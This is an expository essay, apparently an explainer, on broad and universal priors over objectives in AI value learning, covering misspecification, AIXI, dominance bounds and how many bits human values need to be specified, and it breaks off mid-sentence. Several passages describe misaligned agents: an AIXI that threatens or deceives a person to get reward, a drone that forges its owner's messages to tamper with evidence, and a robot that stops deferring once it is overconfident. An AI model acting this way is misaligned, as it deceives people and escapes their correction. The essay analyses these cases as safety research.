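# Broad and universal priors over objectives as a remedy for misspecification

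## What problem is a broad prior over objectives meant to solve?

In value learning, an AI system works out what people want from evidence, such as their choices, corrections and instructions, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down in full. The method is usually Bayesian. The designers supply a set of candidate goals with a starting weight on each, and the system adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. The system can only learn a goal that is in the set, so some researchers have proposed making the set very broad, so that it almost surely contains whatever people want. The extreme version includes every goal that a computer program could express.

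In more detail, an agent of this kind starts with candidate utility functions, each of them a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The weights $P(U)$ that it puts on them before seeing any feedback are its prior over objectives. It also needs an observation model, $P(D \mid U)$, which is the probability of seeing feedback $D$ if $U$ is what the person wants. (Statisticians call this the likelihood.) Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the weights after the feedback:

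$$P(U\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'}P(D\mid U')\,P(U')}$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates by their posterior weight:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_U P(U\mid D)\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$$

The observation model contains the assumptions about human psychology. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a common one, that the person is "noisily rational" and picks each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{value}/\beta)$. With $\beta$ near zero the person always picks the best option, and with a very large $\beta$ they pick at random.

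Keeping a whole distribution over objectives, and not just the best guess, can give an agent a reason to defer to people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as the robot knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking at once has an expected value of +10. But if the robot explains its plan and lets Harriet switch it off, she will stop it in the 40% of cases where the booking is bad. In the other 60% the booking is worth +30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, and the robot defers to her. This benefit depends on the robot getting more evidence about the reward. Russell points out in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that once nothing further can be learned about the reward, an uncertain agent behaves exactly like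 one whose fixed goal is the average of the candidates.

### Goodhart's law

The other reason for uncertainty is what can happen when a machine pursues a slightly wrong goal very hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A written-down goal is usually a proxy for what people want, and it may track what they want well until something starts to optimise it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will be disappointed on average, since height is an imperfect sign of ability (regressional Goodhart). Strong optimisation can push outcomes outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated (extremal). Changing a proxy may not affect the goal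 it is correlated with, just as carrying an umbrella does not cause rain (causal). Other agents may also game the measure (adversarial).

Bayesian inference seems well suited to the regressional kind. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the true value $y$ varies by about 1 either way, and the measurement $x$ is $y$ plus or minus 10, with even odds. Picking the largest $x$ mostly selects for noise of +10. Someone who knows how the noise works can subtract 10 from readings near 10, add 10 to readings near −10, and recover $y$ almost exactly.

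*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies the same idea to goals. In its example, a designer tests a robot's reward function in terrain without lava. The function doesn't account for lava, so the robot drives straight through it when it later meets some. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the true one, since a designer is likely to have written a function that led to good behaviour in the terrain they had in mind. Reward functions on which lava is a disaster fit that evidence as well as any others, so the robot still gives weight to them and has a reason to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has made the general claim. *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* summarises his way around Goodhart's law as accounting properly for all the uncertainty people have about their values, including uncertainty about whether they have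 accounted for it all.

### When the truth is missing

Demski and Garrabrant warn that trusting the Bayesian estimate only makes sense if one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, an assumption called realizability. When that assumption fails, the agent's model is misspecified.

A robot that learns a person's objective can fail if the true objective is not among the candidates it considers. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet cares about paperclips and staples, whose values add up to a dollar, and she values a paperclip at 12¢. Her robot is certain from the outset that the figure lies between 25¢ and 75¢. As it watches her, it gradually becomes certain that the figure is 25¢, the closest value it considers possible. It then stops asking permission and stops giving her the chance to turn it off, so the safety that its uncertainty provided is also lost.

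The other way is for the observation model to be wrong, so that the agent misreads feedback about objectives it does consider. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who loses after making a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that assumes perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. The machine considered both winning and losing as possible aims, but it had no model of how people blunder.

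Milli and colleagues studied these two faults separately in a simple repeated game, where a simulated person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, ten by default. A robot that acted on the single best-fitting set of weights took the same actions with a wrong $\beta$ as with the right one. A robot that acted on the full Bayesian average, which is optimal when the model is correct, did not have this protection. Missing features did more harm. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, but it still earned more reward than a blindly obedient one.

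A missing feature can make a robot disobey. If three actions have feature scores (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no pair of weights makes the middle action strictly the best, so the robot will never obey an order to take it, however often the person repeats the order. With a third feature on which the middle action does well, some weights make it the best, and the robot can make sense of the order. Milli and colleagues conclude that a robot should have a more complex model to err on the side of obedience. This directly supports breadth, though in their setting "broader" means a few extra features in a linear formula.

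Another response to misspecification leaves the hypothesis space unchanged. Bobu, Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that methods which track uncertainty over objectives still assume that one of their hypotheses is correct. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther away from her. The robot cannot represent objectives that depend on its distance from the person, so it takes the push as evidence about something else and learns a preference she does not have. In their method, the robot estimates how relevant a correction is to the objectives it can represent, and learns less from corrections that fit them badly. This reduced the unintended learning in a user study with a real robot arm. Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations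 and Physical Corrections*, count inverse reward design itself among the methods that assume the wanted objective is in the space.

### Eighty choices out of a hundred

A toy calculation shows how bad the problem can get, and how cheap the cure looks. A person chooses between two options a hundred times and picks the left one 80 times. The agent considers two hypotheses and gives them equal weight. Under hypothesis A the person mildly prefers left and picks it 60% of the time. Under hypothesis B they are indifferent and pick it 50% of the time. Every left choice multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every right choice multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After all hundred choices the odds stand at

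$$1.2^{80}\times 0.8^{20}\approx 25{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of A. Yet A is wrong too, and not by a little: if it were true, 80 or more left choices would turn up about once in 60,000 runs of a hundred. Nothing in Bayes' rule registers this, because the rule only ever compares the candidates with one another.

The mistake can leave the person worse off. Under the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, choosing left 60% of the time corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.41 between the options, and choosing it 80% of the time to a gap of about 1.39. Suppose getting the left option now lowers the person's utility by 1 unit. An agent that believes A will very confidently hand over the right option, even though the left one would still have been better for the person.

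Now add the true hypothesis, under which the person picks left 80% of the time, but give it only a thousandth of A's prior weight. The evidence favours it over A by

$$\left(\tfrac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{80}\times\left(\tfrac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{20}\approx 9{,}400 \text{ to } 1,$$

and after dividing by a thousand it still leads by about 9 to 1. The handicap took roughly 75 choices to work off. Had the starting weight been a millionth of A's, it would have taken about 150, because a small prior weight matters only through its logarithm. Demski and Garrabrant give the general form of this: measured by the log of the probability it gives to the data, a Bayesian agent's predictions never fall behind those of any hypothesis in its set by more than the log of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. So a tiny weight on the truth costs a fixed sum of evidence, paid once, while a weight of zero can never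 be made good. I think this is the case for breadth at its strongest, and within its assumptions it is correct.

The assumptions include the observation model, and a broader set of objectives does not correct errors in it. The hypothesis that overtook A described how often the person picks left. The agent converted that rate into a utility gap of 1.39 by assuming $\beta = 1$. A steadier person, with a $\beta$ of about 0.29, would also pick left 80% of the time with a gap of only 0.41. If the agent is watching such a person, it now predicts their choice rate perfectly but overestimates their preference more than threefold, so it will give up the 1 unit when it should not.

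### The proposal

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski presents a broader prior as the obvious fix for one that is overconfident in a wrong conclusion. He doubts that this is enough, partly because it is unclear how much a modest weight on the true objective protects it once the agent optimises the mixture. Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability is needed, meaning that the prior must include the true objective. In his own research, he defines the target as the output of a process that constructs a utility function from a person's preferences, so the right answer is in the set by definition, provided the set of possible utilities is "massive enough that we're confident we didn't miss anything". Demski was inclined instead to look for methods that work without realizability. A massive enough set may not be available in practice, and people may not have an exact utility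 function, in which case there is no true one to include.

Russell's advice in *Human Compatible* is close to Armstrong's: "Always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible." This rules out assigning zero probability to any such preference, but it does not require spreading probability evenly. Russell uses the phrase "fairly broad prior belief" for something much more modest, a new household robot's expectations, tailored to the US market. A theorem also supports the rule against zero probabilities. As Russell reports in *If We Succeed*, a robot that treats its task as a cooperative game with a person whose reward it does not know has non-negative value to that person, but only under assumptions about the bias of its prior and about the prior's support, the set of reward functions to which it gives any weight.

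The rule is hard to follow. Harriet might dislike staples so much that she would pay to be rid of them, so the robot has to allow negative values. She might value paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends, which no single number can express. Or she might care about something that nobody listed. A climate-managing robot whose list includes sea level, rainfall and hurricanes but not the colour of the sky will turn the sky orange if that slightly improves the listed attributes. Russell wants the robot's initial uncertainty to cover an unbounded number of unknown attributes, and in 2019 knew of no working example. Each of these extensions adds a kind of preference that the previous set could not express, and there is no obvious place to stop before including everything a program can compute. A universal prior is attractive because it gives some weight to every computable utility function,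 with more weight on those with shorter programs.

The 80-in-100 example makes this idea look stronger than it is. It had only three hypotheses, and whoever wrote the third already knew the answer. Among all computable utility functions, the true one may start with far less than a thousandth of the weight, and the less it starts with, the more feedback the agent needs. The person's mistakes in the example also followed a known formula. It is unclear whether an agent can separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make when it has to learn both, or what it can learn if something has tampered with the feedback. Program length depends on the programming language, and a utility function depends on the terms in which the agent describes the world, so either choice might determine what the agent learns. Some short programs may contain agents that have reasons to predict well for a time.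 It is also unclear whether the weights converge when even a huge set of hypotheses lacks the truth, whether maximising the average is safe when the set does contain it, and how much of the argument still holds once engineers replace an uncomputable prior with a computable one.

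## How is a universal prior over utility functions built, and what does it guarantee?

The weights in a universal prior come from Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs or computes an object. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines it for a string $x$ as

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):T(p)=x\}$$

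where $T$ is a fixed computer, the reference machine, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a million zeros has a very low $K$, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a $K$ of around a million, because there are too few short programs to go round. At most one string in about a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The definition carries over to functions: $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that takes in an outcome and returns its utility under $U$. These lengths depend on the programming language, though for any two languages the difference is never more than a fixed number of bits.

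No program can compute $K$ for every object. Suppose someone has found a 500-bit program that prints $x$. To be sure it is the shortest, they would have to know that none of the shorter programs still running will ever print $x$, and no general method can determine that.

Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior in 1964. Suppose the machine reads its program from a tape of fair coin flips. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the chance that the output begins with $x$ is

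$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output starts with $x$. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. The construction requires that no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from going above 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses an equivalent definition that looks more like ordinary Bayesian learning. It lists every probabilistic predictor that a computer can approximate from below, gives the $i$-th one a weight of $2^{-K(i)}$, and takes the weighted average of their predictions. The two constructions give results that differ by at most a constant factor.

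### Building the learner

Solomonoff's prior assigns probabilities to data. To get a prior over objectives, the designer instead lists programs that compute utility functions, and must decide what each program receives and returns. A program might receive the whole history of the agent's actions and observations and return a number between 0 and 1, so that no candidate can outweigh the others just by returning enormous numbers.

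The learner then goes through all programs in this format, starting with the shortest. Some of them never return an answer, and no algorithm can weed all of these out beforehand, so an idealised learner runs the programs in parallel and counts each one when it finishes. It gives program $p$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Many programs compute the same function (adding a useless instruction changes the program but not the function), and the function's prior weight is their total. The shortest program contributes most of it, so the weight is roughly $2^{-K(U)}$. Multiplying by the observation model and renormalising gives

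$$P(U\mid D)=\frac{2^{-K(U)}\,P(D\mid U)}{\sum_{U'}2^{-K(U')}\,P(D\mid U')}$$

and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under these weights.

In a small example, a robot that brings someone drinks has three candidate utility functions instead of infinitely many. Under the first, coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, and under the second, the reverse. Each takes 10 bits to write down. Under the third, coffee is worth 1 before noon and tea is worth 1 after noon. This one takes 18 bits, so it starts with 1/256 of the weight of either of the others. In the observation model, the person asks for the drink they prefer 90% of the time.

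For three days the person asks for coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. The time-dependent function gives these six requests a probability of $0.9^6\approx 0.53$. Each of the simpler functions gets three requests right and three wrong, so its probability is $0.9^3\times 0.1^3\approx 0.0007$. The evidence favours the time-dependent function over each simpler one by 729 to 1, which outweighs its 256 times smaller prior. After renormalising, it has 59% of the weight and the other two have about 21% each. On the fourth afternoon, tea has an expected utility of 0.79 and coffee 0.21, since the "always tea" function also favours tea, so the robot serves tea.

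### Dewey's value learner

The drinks robot updates on past requests and then acts once. An agent that acts repeatedly also has to consider what it will learn later. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a general design for such agents, which he called value learners. In simplified notation, the agent with history $h$ chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{h_m}P_1(h_m\mid h,a)\sum_U P_2(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

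Here $h_m$ is a complete history, meaning everything the agent will have done and observed by its last step, $m$. $P_1$ is the agent's model of the world, which gives the probability of each complete history if the agent takes action $a$ now. $U(h_m)$ is the value that the utility function $U$ assigns to that history. $P_2(U\mid h_m)$ is the weight given to $U$ based on all the evidence in that history. With a universal prior over objectives, $P_2(U\mid h_m)$ is proportional to $2^{-K(U)}$ times the probability of the evidence under $U$.

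The weights in $P_2$ are those at the end of the history, not those at the moment of choice. *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose each is equally likely to be the right destination, a correct delivery is worth 1, and asking the owner first reduces utility by 0.1. Flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5. If the drone asks, $P_2$ puts its weight on the utility function that favours whichever place the owner names, so asking and then delivering there is worth 0.9. If the drone judged those same futures by its present weights, each delivery would still have only a 0.5 chance of being correct. Asking would then be worth 0.4, less than flying straight there, so the drone would not ask.

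The same feature can cause trouble if the agent can produce the evidence itself. If $P_2$ treats any message from the owner's phone as proof, and the drone can send messages from that phone, then the drone can make the nearer address the correct one.

Dewey's design can learn any initially unknown utility function, but only if the designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. The formula does not specify $P_2$. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* states more generally that any process for learning rewards, whether it uses questions and answers or watches people's behaviour, amounts to a rule that turns histories into probabilities over reward functions. Choosing that rule is the same as choosing the learning algorithm. A universal prior supplies only half of the rule, because it does not specify what counts as evidence.

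### AIXI and general utility functions

AIXI, the best-known agent with a universal prior, applies the prior to something else. Hutter's agent is uncertain about its environment but takes its reward as given. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and it follows the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R(\pi,q)$$

where $q$ ranges over the programs for an environment that fit the history so far, and $R(\pi,q)$ is the total future reward that policy $\pi$ would collect in environment $q$. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat this kind of "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

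AIXI has to learn which actions lead to reward, but not what the reward stands for. Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, imagines an AIXI that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent will work out that it can threaten or deceive Bob into pushing the button, or replace him with someone else. Heinisch instead proposes giving the agent a utility function over histories. This loses no generality, because "the sum of the rewards received" is one such function. But she calls it a strictly harder problem, since somebody has to know the utility function ahead of time.

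Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, bring AIXI's setting much closer to Dewey's. Their agent still receives a reward signal, but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with the signal.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyze AIXI with a general utility function. They keep the universal prior over environments, with weights of $2^{-K}$, but replace the sum of rewards with a function $u$ of the entire history, which may be infinite. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Events in the very distant future can therefore change the utility only very slightly.

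Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can press a button once for a reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the time step when it presses. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter assume a single known $u$, but their result is also relevant to value learners because the inner sum in Dewey's formula, $\sum_U P_2(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$, is a single function of the history. With a finite horizon $m$, it depends only on the first $m$ steps, so it is continuous and an optimal policy exists. If the agent's life has no fixed end, the existence of an optimal policy also requires that very late evidence cannot change the weights much and that the utilities are bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal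 AI*, found that with a Solomonoff-like prior, expected utility cannot rank policies if the utility is an unbounded computable function of the agent's perceptions.

The prior also has to include programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to the next observation add up to less than 1. The missing probability needs an interpretation, and a common one is that it is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction. If the first step's reward is weighted by one half and each later step's by half the previous weight, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. They argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. One way to act on that interpretation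 is to assume the worst continuation, which gives the same values as the standard formula when rewards are non-negative and can be zero.

### How uncomputable the ideal is

No computer can run either agent exactly, but some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer and converge on the right one, even if nobody can tell how close the current answer is. Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard, but AIXI does not. One reason is that determining whether two actions have exactly the same value can be impossible even in the limit. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter get a limit-computable agent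 by changing that definition and accepting any policy within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Wyeth and Hutter find that the worst-case reading helps a little with general utility functions. If a program can approximate $u$ from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, then a program can also approximate the value of the optimal policy from below. Under the death reading this can fail, such as when some rewards are negative. They note that the result doesn't directly improve on the earlier $\varepsilon$-optimal agent, for which limit computability was already enough.

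None of this helps anyone choose $u$. In his post about the work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says he doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that the paper doesn't address this problem directly. A universal prior over utility functions is an attempt to avoid writing one down.

### The guarantee

The main guarantee concerns prediction, and its proof takes one line. The learner's overall probability for the feedback $D$ is a sum with one term for each utility function. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true function $U^*$:

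$$\xi(D)=\sum_U 2^{-K(U)}P(D\mid U)\;\ge\;2^{-K(U^*)}P(D\mid U^*)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2\xi(D)\;\le\;-\log_2P(D\mid U^*)+K(U^*)$$

A predictor's log-loss, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. A predictor that assigned the event a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one that assigned it 1/1,024 loses ten. However long the feedback goes on, the learner's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew $U^*$ from the start by at most $K(U^*)$ bits. This is the bound from Demski and Garrabrant with the prior weight filled in.

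Hutter states the property, usually called dominance, as $\xi(x)\ge c\cdot 2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x)$ for any computable process $\rho$ that might generate the data. The constant $c$ depends only on the reference machine. If the true feedback process has complexity $K$, the excess loss is at most $K$ bits plus a constant.

In the drinks example, the time-dependent function starts with 1/513 of the total weight, so the robot's predictions can never fall more than about 9 bits behind those of someone who knew that function from the start. After three days they are already 8.2 bits behind, so they will fall behind by less than one more bit over the rest of the person's life, whatever the person asks for.

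Solomonoff also proved a bound on the errors in the probabilities themselves. The squared differences between the learner's probability for each new bit of data and the true probability, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most about $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K$, or $0.35K$. For a feedback process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 350, ignoring a constant that depends on the machine. The learner can therefore expect to be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 of its infinitely many predictions. Leike and Hutter give the corresponding bound for wrong predictions. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes at most $E+O(\sqrt E)$.

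These results are strong for a method that starts with nothing but the ability to run programs. They require only that the true process is computable, which is a much weaker assumption than those built into a hand-written list of features.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers predictions of feedback, but an agent also has to judge outcomes on which it gets no feedback. The time-dependent function in the drinks example assigns coffee a value of 1 before noon, which includes 3 a.m. Suppose that adding the exception "but not while the person is asleep" takes 12 more bits. If the robot has never offered a drink at night, the functions with and without the exception give identical probabilities to every request it has seen, so their odds stay at the prior's 4,096 to 1 against the exception. More daytime requests would not change these odds, so the robot could predict them as well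 as anyone could and still wake the person at night to offer coffee.

The prior gives less weight to utility functions with exceptions that nobody has mentioned, because each exception makes the program longer. In *Inverse Reward Design*, reward functions under which lava is disastrous kept enough weight to make the robot careful. Under a universal prior, the robot's caution depends on how many bits it takes to say "lava is bad" and on how bad the lava would be.

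The bound also limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. A bound of 1,000 bits allows 50 occasions on which the learner gave odds of about a million to one against what then happened, since each adds 20 bits to the total. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these errors come early, while the agent is still only making drinks, so they could come on the day it takes over something important. Some programs behave exactly like the true one until a particular date and then differ, and the learner can't rule them out until that date has passed. A short program can specify a distant date if the date has a simple description.

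*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* applies this worry to value learners. It argues that even if we knew what counts as evidence about the utility function humanity would endorse on reflection, it seems very difficult to prove that the agent is safe for its entire lifetime, rather than only eventually. A weaker result may be possible, such as a bound on how far from optimal the agent is likely to be after a given number of steps. That would be more useful than an asymptotic guarantee, but it would still allow mistakes in the meantime, including permanent ones.

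The guarantee also does not cover uncomputable processes. A person who finds out what the agent predicts and then does whatever it rated less likely can defeat any predictor. If the agent uses the exact universal prior, the person would have to work out something uncomputable to do this, so the theorem does not apply to them. But a real agent would use a computable approximation, and an ordinary program can work out that approximation's predictions and act against them. Different approximations also need not converge on the same predictions, so using one loses part of what made the exact prior universal.

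Some objectives are also uncomputable, such as ensuring that humanity survives forever. A program has to return its answer after reading a finite part of the history, and no finite part can show that humanity will survive forever, so the prior excludes this objective. The prior does include versions with a deadline or a discount rate, and an agent would have to use one of those instead.

### Fixing or learning the observation model

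A sufficiently broad prior over objectives is easy to describe, but the agent also needs an observation model to update it. In one online discussion of agents with uncertain goals, a participant suggested the Solomonoff prior over programs. Another asked what these programs take as input and output, and how the agent would compute likelihood ratios between them from camera images and memories of past actions. A program that assigns a number to every outcome doesn't specify how likely a person is to say "tea, please". The observation model supplies that probability, and the designer can either fix the model or have the agent learn it.

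If the designer fixes the observation model, the agent's prior is broad only over utility functions. The drinks robot, for example, assumed that people ask for what they prefer 90% of the time. With a fixed model, the agent has a definite way to learn from each piece of feedback, and the bound of $K(U^*)$ bits holds if the model describes people's behavior correctly. If it doesn't, a very broad set of utility functions can make matters worse, because the set is likely to contain one that fits the person's mistakes as if they were preferences.

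Suppose a person always wants coffee in the morning but orders by pressing a button, and on dark mornings can't see which button is which. Over 20 dark mornings they press coffee 10 times and tea 10 times. Under the fixed model, a utility function that always favours coffee gives this record a probability of $0.9^{10}\times0.1^{10}$. A function with an added clause saying the person is indifferent between the drinks when it is dark makes each press a coin flip, so the probability is $0.5^{20}$. The evidence favours indifference by about 27,000 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior penalty for a clause of 14 bits. A system with a broad prior would therefore infer that either drink will do on dark mornings. A system whose narrow prior excluded that clause would predict the button presses much less well but would keep serving coffee, which is what the person wants.

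The alternative is to be broad about both. The agent then considers pairs, each made up of a utility function $U$ and an observation model $L$, and weights them by their joint complexity:

$$P(U\mid D)\;\propto\;\sum_L 2^{-K(U,L)}\,P_L(D\mid U)$$

Here $P_L(D\mid U)$ is the probability of the feedback $D$ if the person's utility function is $U$ and they give feedback as $L$ describes. The prior now includes the pair "wants coffee, can't see the buttons in the dark". The guarantee on prediction now requires only that the feedback process be computable, not that the designer's assumptions about human psychology be right. Designers can also let the agent learn only part of the feedback process, for example how often people make mistakes but not what kinds.

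The bound for this agent applies only to $U$ and $L$ as a pair, because predictions depend only on the two combined. For example, the hypothesis that a person wants coffee but can't see the buttons gives each press the same probability as the hypothesis that the person has no preference in the dark and presses accurately. Watching more mornings therefore doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, which depend only on how many bits each takes to write.

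## How much feedback would it take to specify human values?

By the dominance bound, an agent with a universal prior incurs a penalty of at most $K(U^*)$ bits for not knowing the true utility function in advance. If the shortest program for human values is a few thousand bits long, one person could supply that much information by answering questions for a few weeks. If it is billions of bits long, that would take tens of thousands of years of work. Nobody knows the true length, and there are serious arguments for both a short program and a long one.

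### The case for a long program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, has long argued that human values are complex. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) notes that newcomers to the problem often propose a simple design as the solution. He thinks a solution exists but is not simple, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. A weak happiness maximiser might give people more freedom because freedom makes them a little happier, but a powerful one could fill the universe with blissful brains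 that have no freedom.

Each item on the list also involves a lot of unstated detail. In Arbital's example, someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI first suggests tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds a fact the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones, so it makes the program longer.

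In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) run the same test on moral theories by imagining an all-powerful genie that enforces a set of principles exactly as stated. If the principle is to minimise human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. They also cite evidence from psychology, including an experiment in which researchers asked men which of two women's faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photo. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

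This is good evidence that nobody can write human values down by hand, but it doesn't show that the shortest program specifying them is long. For example, the first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print them. The photo experiment shows that people report their preferences unreliably, which affects the quality of feedback more than the length of the program. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that the values people would hold after reflection might be simpler than their present ones. Arbital's point that hardly any 1,000-byte strings have a much shorter program applies to strings picked at random, which human values were not, since evolution and culture shaped them.

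The only recent figure for a long specification is a conjecture in *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) that many tasks, possibly including translation and drafting emails, would take more than a million lines of code to specify formally. At 40 characters a line, a million lines is about 320 million bits before compression.

### A bound from the genome

Genomes give an upper bound on the information needed to specify human values. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that contains the human genome, the genomes of some crops and a little biochemistry. With enough computing power, it could simulate groups of people and study what they value. The post estimates the data at around 10 billion bits, but says this may be ten or a hundred times too much because most DNA has little to do with values. Asimov Press' *How Much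 Information is in DNA?* gives 4.6 billion bits for one person's compressed DNA. The figure drops below 120 million bits if the decompressor already has a reference genome, but a program that starts from nothing would have to include that genome too.

The obvious objection is that people also get their values from upbringing and culture. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares the genome to a specification of a neural network's architecture, training signal and update rule. What the network learns also depends on its training data. Simulating whole societies doesn't fully answer the objection, because the simulated societies would develop their own languages, religions and customs. Specifying the history that actually happened takes extra bits. The post accepts that its bound leaves out history and social context.

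Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Arbital raises the possibility that a machine with only about 100 states could pick out human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appeared. If such a program exists, a universal prior would give it a high weight, though no real computer could run it. A real agent needs values in a form it can use. The LessWrong post compares specifying values in that form to running a zoo. People learn to run a zoo from perhaps twenty thick books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, or about $10^8$ bytes. The post's high estimate is a library of a hundred volumes on each of a hundred subjects, up to $10^{12}$ bytes with illustrations. The range is therefore 800 million to 8 trillion bits.

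### Pointing to values through a model of people

Books are short because their readers already know a great deal. In the same way, an agent that has a good model of people might not need a list of their values, only an instruction that picks out the relevant part of the model. If $\theta$ is the model, then

$$K(U^*)\le K(\theta)+K(U^*\mid\theta)+c$$

where $K(U^*\mid\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program for human values that can consult $\theta$, and $c$ is a small constant. The model may be huge, but the agent can learn it from ordinary text and observation, without anyone rating outcomes. Only the second term has to come from feedback about values.

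In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how short such programs can be for other tasks. They looked for the shortest program that brings a pretrained language model up to a given score. The program's length includes any training data, prompts or extra weights, but not the model itself. On school mathematics problems, their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For instruction following, the best scores took a little over 10 million bits. These lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist.

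These results make pointing look promising, but they come from mathematics problems, which have answers that anyone can check. A program that points to "what people praise" may be about as short as one that points to "what people would want if they understood the consequences", and a test score would not show which one the agent had found. A pointer also works only if the model already contains the right concept. As a commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out, a language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction in its internal activity, but sending that one number to an alien would not explain what an elephant is.

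### From bits to comparisons

Much feedback consists of comparisons, in which a person says which of two outcomes is better. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states in a lemma that a choice among $N$ fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a comparison conveys at most one bit.

Mistakes reduce this. Suppose that 10% of answers flip at random, and the agent always asks a question that splits its remaining weight evenly, so that before the answer each reply has a probability of 1/2. The true utility function gives the correct reply a probability of 0.9. A correct reply therefore multiplies its weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, a gain of 0.85 bits. A flipped reply multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is

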